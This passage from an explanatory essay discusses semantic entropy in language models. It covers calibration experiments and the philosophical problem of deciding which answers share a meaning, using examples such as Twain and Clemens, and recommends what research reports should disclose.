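The relative probabilities of different wordings within each class stay the same, so the entire reduction in loss comes from correcting the class probabilities. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated for $B$ exactly when no such adjustment, chosen according to the model's confidence, can lower its loss.

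They then assume that ordinary training finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn. For this improvement, the model must adjust its first token according to how likely its answer is to fall in each class, so it must predict its own distribution over classes before it starts to answer. They therefore expect a model to be calibrated for $B$ if it can easily learn to predict this distribution. This last part of the argument is a conjecture with partial proofs.

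The conjecture implies that base models, which have learned only to predict text, should be calibrated when they answer directly. Reinforcement learning can break calibration because it optimises a different objective. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, can also break it because the model may not be able to predict its final answer before it has reasoned.

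Nakkiran and colleagues tested this in more than 650 experiments, with Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions, and sampled 50 answers to each question. The table shows the calibration error, a smoothed average gap between confidence and accuracy, for three sizes of Qwen3 on mostly competition-level mathematics. The last column shows the instruction-tuned version's lowest and highest errors across the same three styles of answer.

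| Size | Base, short answer | Base, full sentence | Base, chain of thought | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.230 | 0.099–0.941 |
| 8 billion | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.203 | 0.126–0.947 |
| 14 billion | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.202 | 0.154–0.951 |

Answering in full sentences hardly affected the base models' calibration, even though it allowed many more wordings. Larger base models were no better calibrated than smaller ones. Among three versions of Mistral-7B, the base model and the one trained on example responses were better calibrated than the one also trained on preferences between responses.

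The forecasting condition was tested separately on grade-school word problems. Small adapters trained on five Qwen2.5 base models learned to produce the final answer immediately, imitating the distribution of answers each model gave in each of the three styles. The gap, which is the adapter's average loss minus the model's semantic entropy, measures how far the forecast falls short of a perfect one. Models with a small gap were also well calibrated. The large gaps came from chain of thought and from the smallest model when it answered in full sentences.

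This tests more than a semantic entropy probe does, because the adapter must predict the probability of each class, not just whether the entropy is high. Researchers don't need the right answers to run the test, so they could repeat it for any grouping.

### Whether calibration can select a grouping

Calibration cannot single out one grouping. A grouping that puts every answer in the same class always passes, because the model's confidence is then 100% and the reference answer is always in that class. And a model whose probabilities exactly matched the true distribution of answers would be calibrated under every grouping. The test can reject a grouping only when the model's probabilities are wrong in a way that shows up under that grouping.

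The groupings that pass need not even be neighbours in fineness. Suppose a model answers many questions about dates and always spreads its probability over three days in the same pattern:

| Model's answer | Probability | Share of questions on which it is right |
|---|---|---|
| A day in 1998 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Another day in 1998 | 0.3 | 10% |
| A day in 1999 | 0.2 | 40% |

If we group the model's answers by day, it is 50% confident and right half the time. If we group them by year, it is 80% confident but right only 60% of the time. If we group them by decade, it is 100% confident and always right. The model is calibrated by day and by decade but not by year, although all three are reasonable ways to group dates.

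The test is also unaffected by how a judge divides the answers outside the largest class. If six of ten answers agree, the confidence is 0.6 whether the other four form one group or four, but the entropy is 0.67 with one group and 1.23 with four. A judge could therefore make many false splits among the less common answers without affecting this kind of calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues consider a stricter version that covers the probability of every class, but think it too demanding to hold in general.

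A grouping can also fail the test and still be right about meaning. When the base models used chain of thought on grade-school math problems, their most common answer was nearly always right but often made up well under 100% of the samples. The models were therefore poorly calibrated, even though comparing numbers is a sound way to group these answers. Grouping wrong numbers with the right one could raise the models' confidence and improve their calibration, but it would be a worse grouping.

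The conjecture concerns which classes a model can predict, whether or not they match meanings. For example, sorting answers by whether they begin with a vowel might meet its condition if a model can easily predict the first letter. Nakkiran and colleagues present this generality as a strength, since their results are "not tied to a fixed notion of semantics". The generality also means a researcher needs some other reason to prefer one successful grouping to another.

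In practice, an outside model also helped to form the classes. For factual questions answered in full sentences, Qwen3-14B-Instruct first reduced each response to a short answer, then judged which short answers agreed. Its instructions determine how much detail the short answers keep. For a place, it keeps only the most precise part, so "Seattle, Washington" becomes "Seattle". It writes full dates in a standard format but leaves a bare year alone, so "1998" and "1 October 1998" are still different when it starts judging agreement. The experiments vary the model, its training and the style of answer, but do not compare different ways of grouping the same answers.

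*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) makes the choice of grouping explicit. A researcher first declares which phrases stand for which state, for example by assigning two phrases to "urgent" and one to "routine". Irrelevant, ambiguous or out-of-scope phrases go into a separate class. The method then adds up the language model's probabilities for each state and calibrates the totals against probabilities derived from the evidence and a scientific model.

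## Whether the grouping belongs to the model, the judge or the question

Neither calibration nor a model's verdicts on its own answers single out one grouping, so it is still unclear whose uncertainty a semantic entropy score describes. A short argument concludes that it is partly the judge's:

1. The model supplies only a probability distribution over strings.
2. This distribution does not determine which strings mean the same.
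3. Semantic entropy changes with the grouping, even when the distribution stays fixed.
4. Semantic entropy is therefore not a property of the model alone.

The score is a function $f(P, E)$ of the distribution $P$ and the relation $E$ that holds between answers with the same meaning. If $P$ does not determine $E$, and $f$ changes with $E$, then $P$ alone is not enough to calculate the score.

The example from Kuhn and colleagues shows how little the probabilities settle. Their model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. There are five ways to group three strings:

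| Grouping | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| All three separate | 0.94 |
| "It's Paris" with "London" | 0.69 |
| "Paris" with "London" | 0.67 |
| "Paris" with "It's Paris" | 0.33 |
| All three together | 0 |

Anyone who reads English will choose 0.33, but nothing in the three probabilities favours it. With ten different strings, there are 115,975 possible groupings.

Kuhn and colleagues more or less accept the second premise, describing meaning as an invariance among outputs "which is not present in the model specification". Yet Farquhar and colleagues say that their method estimates "the uncertainty the LLM has over the meaning of its generation", which suggests that the uncertainty belongs to the model. Elsewhere they say more cautiously that the method "moves towards" estimating the entropy of meanings, as far as that is possible.

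### A model is more than one distribution

The first premise is true only of the information the formula uses. Researchers can also learn about a model from its answers to other prompts and from its hidden states, which probes can use to partly predict semantic entropy. The argument therefore applies to the score that researchers currently compute, and leaves open whether they could compute a different one from the model alone.

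The premise also overstates the model's role, because researchers influence the distribution too. They write the prompt and set the temperature. Farquhar and colleagues also restricted sampling at each step to the 50 most probable tokens, and then to the smallest set of those that made up 90% of the probability. Even the entropy over strings depends partly on such choices.

The arithmetic behind the third premise is undisputed, but it may not show that semantic entropy itself depends on the judge. If one grouping of the answers is correct, a judge that groups them differently gets the wrong score, just as a faulty thermometer gives the wrong reading without changing the temperature of the room. The scores would then vary because of the judges' errors, while semantic entropy itself stayed the same.

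This objection works only if something makes one grouping correct. Under the second premise, the distribution over answers to a single prompt can't do that, but the rest of the model's behaviour or the way people use words still could.

### Whether wider behaviour fixes the grouping

The most serious objection is to the second premise. Two models may give the same answers to one prompt with the same frequencies, but use the words in those answers differently elsewhere. Their wider behaviour might then determine which answers mean the same for each model.

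*Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (Quine, 1951) offers some support for this. Quine is sceptical about meanings as objects, complaining that it is not clear "when we have two and when we have one". But he also says that whether two expressions are synonymous ordinarily depends on how people use them. If the same is true of a language model, a researcher could look for the grouping in the model's answers to other prompts.

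Quine considers a test that goes back to Leibniz, in which two expressions are synonymous if swapping one for the other never changes whether a statement is true. A researcher could adapt this to a model by collecting statements that contain one expression, swapping in the other, and asking the model whether each version is true. If its answers never change with the swap, the model treats the two expressions alike.

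The result depends on which statements the researcher includes. "Bachelor" has fewer than ten letters, but "unmarried man" does not, so swapping them can turn a true statement about spelling into a false one. Quine suggests setting such cases aside, which requires deciding in advance what counts as a word. The test can also miss differences. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" may apply to exactly the same animals, so one could replace the other in many plain descriptions without making them false. If the model's verdicts are stable, adding a statement to the test can split groups but cannot merge them, as with adding a test input for programs.

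The philosopher Donald Davidson treated a theory of meaning as an empirical theory of how a speaker uses language. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains why evidence about one sentence is not enough. Suppose an interpreter decides that the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if grass is green. Snow is white and grass is green, so both sides are true and the interpreter doesn't notice the mistake. The interpreter discovers it by considering other sentences, such as "Das ist Schnee!" said by a German speaker pointing at snow.

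In the same way, the model's replies to related questions might expose a judge's mistake about two answers. But Davidson's interpreter also observes what prompts people to speak, such as freshly fallen snow. A researcher studying a model that receives only text has no such evidence and must rely on how the model's sentences relate to one another.

Davidson also recognised a circle in interpretation, which Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas describe in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*. An interpreter needs to know what a speaker believes to work out what the speaker's sentence means, but needs to know what the sentence means to find out what the speaker believes. Davidson's solution is to hold one fixed while studying the other. For a language model, a researcher might assume that most of the statements it accepts are true and see which meanings fit, but that assumption would come from the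 researcher rather than the model.

The objection is therefore partly right. A model's wider behaviour constrains the grouping far more than one distribution does, and it could probably settle easy cases, such as whether "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same. In harder cases, researchers would still have to choose which behaviour to count and how to interpret it. The usual method doesn't use this behaviour, since the judge receives only the question and two answers.

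### Mark Twain and Samuel Clemens

Suppose someone repeatedly asks a model who wrote *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, and it answers "Mark Twain" half the time and "Samuel Clemens" the other half. Both answers are right, because Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens's pen name. The semantic entropy is 0 nats if the judge treats the names as one man's and groups the answers together, but ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, if it treats them as two men's and separates the answers.

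If the model answers yes when asked whether Twain was Clemens, 0 is clearly the better score. Its answers differ only in the name used, much as "Paris" and "It's Paris" differ only in wording. But if the model answers no and describes Clemens as a rival novelist, its two answers conflict under that description, even though both are correct.

This is a version of a puzzle that the philosopher Gottlob Frege raised in 1892. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* illustrates it with Lois Lane, who doesn't know that her colleague Clark Kent is Superman. She accepts "Superman is strong" and denies "Clark Kent is strong". If the meaning of each name were only the man it refers to, she would hold contradictory beliefs, yet she does not seem irrational. The LibreTexts textbook chapter *Propositional attitudes* uses Twain and Clemens, two names for the same man,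 to make Frege's point that replacing one name with the other can change whether a report of someone's beliefs is true.

Frege's solution was that a name has a sense as well as a reference. The reference is the person, and the sense is a way of presenting that person. On this view, the score of 0 measures how the answers spread over people, and the score of 0.69 measures how they spread over ways of presenting people.

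Other philosophers hold that a name contributes only its reference to the meaning of a sentence, so the two answers mean the same thing even if the model classifies them as different. Saul Kripke argued that the fault lies in our practice of reporting beliefs. Philosophers have not agreed on a solution to the puzzle, so a researcher cannot use one to decide which score is right.

The definition of entailment doesn't settle this either. The two answers refer to the same man, so neither can be true without the other, and in that sense they entail each other. But Kuhn and colleagues also describe the test informally, as whether a person could infer each sentence from the other, and only someone who knows about the pen name could do that.

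Quine would probably say that the names differ in meaning. He says this of "Morning Star" and "Evening Star", which both name Venus, because astronomers had to discover that they were the same planet. By that standard, the judge that reports an entropy of 0 is relying on literary history as well as the meanings of words.

Which score is better depends on what someone wants to predict. If they want to predict whether the answers to the original question are wrong, 0.69 would be a false alarm, because both answers are right. But suppose the person then asks when the author died, and the model correctly says 1910 if it has just named Twain but guesses if it has just named Clemens. A score of 0.69 would have given some warning of this, unlike a score of 0.

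Another model could give the same two answers equally often but, unlike this one, agree that Twain was Clemens. A judge that receives only the question and the answers gets the same input for both models. Unless its verdicts vary at random, both models must therefore get a semantic entropy of 0, or both must get 0.69. Even a more accurate judge could not give 0 to the model that agrees and 0.69 to the model that denies it, because its input lacks the information that distinguishes them.

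Kuhn and colleagues anticipated this kind of problem in 2023. Their footnote on contested theories of meaning adds that "care should be taken comparing very different models and contexts". In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues moved the warning into the main text and weakened the claim about what a group contains. Kuhn and colleagues had written that all the sentences in a group "share a meaning", whereas Farquhar and colleagues wrote that one can regard them "in many settings" as expressing a similar meaning.

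### The judge as a measure of public meaning

One response is that the judge measures a fact about public meaning. On this view, words get their meaning from how a community uses them, so a judge can be right or wrong about whether two answers mean the same. False splits and false merges are then ordinary measurement errors. This fits well with Quine's description of the lexicographer as "an empirical scientist" who defines "bachelor" as "unmarried man" because people already use the two expressions alike.

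This view suits the main use of semantic entropy, which is to warn people about unreliable answers. A person who reads "Samuel Clemens" will understand the name in the ordinary way, whatever else the model says about Clemens. The view also applies one standard to all models. Both models in the Twain example should score 0 because their answers always name the right man.

The measurement errors are systematic, however. False splits raise the score and false merges lower it, so a report should give the two error rates separately instead of a single accuracy figure. Both rates should be measured on answers similar to those in the study. Several people should label these answers, because one person's opinion is weak evidence of public meaning.

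A report should also explain how much general knowledge the judge needs. "Paracetamol" and "acetaminophen" are names for the same drug, but a fluent English speaker may not know this. If a model uses both names and the judge doesn't treat them as equivalent, the model may look uncertain. This could put a model with wide specialist knowledge at a disadvantage against one that always uses the most common name.

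The comparison with measurement works less well when usage is unsettled. Quine discusses explication, a kind of definition that replaces a vague expression with a more precise one. A good explication preserves the clear uses and sharpens the others. Two explications can agree on every clear use and still differ elsewhere, and choosing one creates a new synonymy.

"Sameness of meaning", as researchers use it, looks like an expression of this kind. Two judges may agree that "Paris" and "It's Paris" match but disagree about whether a full date matches the year alone, as in the BSkyB case. One judge's grouping would give a score of 0 there and the other's 0.64, and there may be no fact about how the expression was already used that makes either score wrong. In such cases, giving both scores and the rule behind each is more honest than giving one score with an error margin.

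### Distinctions the model draws

A second response is that the grouping should follow the distinctions the model itself makes. This fits the description of semantic entropy as the model's own uncertainty about meaning. If the model treats Twain and Clemens as different people, its two answers belong in separate groups and the score is 0.69. Manchingal and colleagues come closest to this approach, because their adapted models group their own answers.

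The result can be a poor guide to whether an answer is right. The table adds a model that mistakenly treats two drug targets, KRAS G12C and KRAS G12D, as two names for one mutation. Each model gives its two answers equally often.

| Model | Well-informed outside judge | Model's own distinctions | Answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees that Twain was Clemens | 0 | 0 | All |
| Denies that Twain was Clemens | 0 | 0.69 | All |
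| Treats the two mutations as one | 0.69 | 0 | Half |

In the last two rows, the outside judge's score matches the reliability of the answers, while the score based on the model's own distinctions gives a false alarm and then misses a real error. The score based on the model's distinctions can still describe the model accurately, because a model can be confident by its own standards and mislead the person who asked.

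In practice, a model may agree that Twain was Clemens when asked directly but give different biographies under the two names. Suppose researchers ask in ten ways whether Twain was Clemens, and the model says no to seven. Treating the names as different answers gives an entropy of 0.69, and treating them as the same answer gives 0. The average weighted by the model's replies is 0.49, which is not the entropy of either grouping. The researchers would do better to report both scores and how often the model supported each grouping.

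Comparing models also becomes harder, because each has its own grouping. A model that makes few distinctions will have few groups, so it may look more certain than a model that is more accurate on the subject. At the extreme, a model that treated all rivers as the same would have zero entropy on every question whose answer is a river.

Researchers who treat the grouping as the model's own should describe the test they used to find the model's distinctions, including the prompts. They should report how often the verdicts changed when the wording changed and, if they compare several models, show where the groupings differ. A score from an outside judge is not enough unless they have checked that the judge's verdicts agree with the model's.

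### The question as part of the measurement

A third response is that uncertainty is always about some question, so the person who asks the question supplies the grouping. The score is no more subjective than a speed, which depends on the choice of a frame of reference. Once someone has specified the question, how the model's answers spread over the possible replies is a fact about the model.

Yalcin (2008), in *Modality and Inquiry*, develops a similar idea about belief, which he later took up in *Belief As Question-Sensitive* (2018). Philosophers often represent a person's beliefs as a set of possible worlds, each specified in full detail. Yalcin argues that people consider much coarser possibilities, which answer "only so many questions". He therefore represents belief relative to a partition, which divides the possible worlds into blocks. A person's overall state of mind is then a function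 that takes a partition and returns the blocks the person has not ruled out. The partition can come from outside the person, but which blocks the function returns depends on the person.

Yalcin also measures how fine a partition is by the logarithm of its number of blocks. His example has 81 blocks, so identifying one takes about 6.34 bits, or 4.39 nats. This is the highest entropy the partition can have, reached when all the blocks are equally likely. Yalcin sets aside the case in which some blocks are more probable than others, which semantic entropy takes into account.

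An example from Mandelkern (2026), in *Mind & Language*, a set of lecture notes, shows why it matters which question someone asks. Susie holds 450 of the 1,000 tickets in a fair lottery, and 550 other people hold one each. Asked whether they think Susie will win, people may well answer no. Asked who they think will win, they may well name Susie. Mandelkern notes that this could be a mistake about probabilities, but the entropies differ without any mistake. For "Will Susie win?", the entropy is

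$$-(0.45\ln 0.45+0.55\ln 0.55)\approx 0.69 \text{ nats}.$$

For "Who will win?", the chain rule adds the entropy among the other 550 people:

$$0.69+0.55\ln 550\approx 4.16 \text{ nats}.$$

Both figures are correct, and they describe the same lottery. Neither is the uncertainty about the lottery in general.

Grouping a language model's old answers more finely, though, is not the same as asking it a finer question. Mandelkern describes a detective who believes the butler committed the crime and has overlooked the chauffeur. He has made up his mind about whether it was the butler, but not about whether it was the butler, the chauffeur or someone else. If he answered "the butler" ten times, the entropy would be zero however finely a judge divided the suspects. His doubt would appear only if someone mentioned the chauffeur. Similarly, researchers who want to know how certain a model is about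 a finer question should ask it that question and sample again.

The third response also has trouble with Twain and Clemens. There is no possible situation in which one of them wrote the book and the other did not, so no partition of possible situations can separate the two answers. Yalcin's partitions are meant to explain how people can fail to believe the consequences of what they believe. He treats statements that are true in exactly the same situations as a different problem, and suggests that they need a further change to the theory. Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal, in *The Role of Questions, Circumstances, and Algorithms in Belief*, argue that tying belief to questions avoids some of these difficulties but runs into closely related ones.

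The person asking can avoid part of the problem by changing the question. "Under what pen name did the author write?" separates the two names, because only "Mark Twain" answers it correctly. "Which person wrote the book?" groups them together. But neither question resolves the case of a model that treats the names as two different people, because its mistake is about the possible answers themselves.

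Even a precise question needs a judge to decide whether answers such as "Samuel Clemens" and "Mark Twain" name the same person, and the judge can get this wrong. The person who asks the question sets the standard for what counts as the same answer, and the judge applies it to the model's answers. A report should therefore state the question and the level of detail it requires, explain how the judge treated partial answers, and say how accurately the judge applied the standard.

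### What a report should state

The table compares what the three responses require, using the model that denies that Twain was Clemens.

| Source of the grouping | Score | What a report should state |
|---|---|---|
| Public meaning | 0 | The rule for sameness, the general knowledge the judge needs, and the rates of false splits and false merges |
| The model's own distinctions | 0.69 | The test that revealed them, and how often the verdicts changed with the wording |
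| The question asked | 0 for the person, 0.69 for the pen name | The exact question, the level of detail, the treatment of partial answers, and how accurately the judge applied the standard |

Combining the first and third approaches makes sense for warning people about wrong answers. The person's question determines which differences matter, and public meaning determines what the answers say. Studying how a model itself tells things apart requires the second approach, because a judge that receives only the question and the answers cannot show this.

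Whichever approach researchers take, they should name the judge and its version, give its full instructions and describe how they sampled the answers. They should also publish the answers and, where possible, the model's probability for each one. Others could then group the same answers by a different standard and see how much the score changes.
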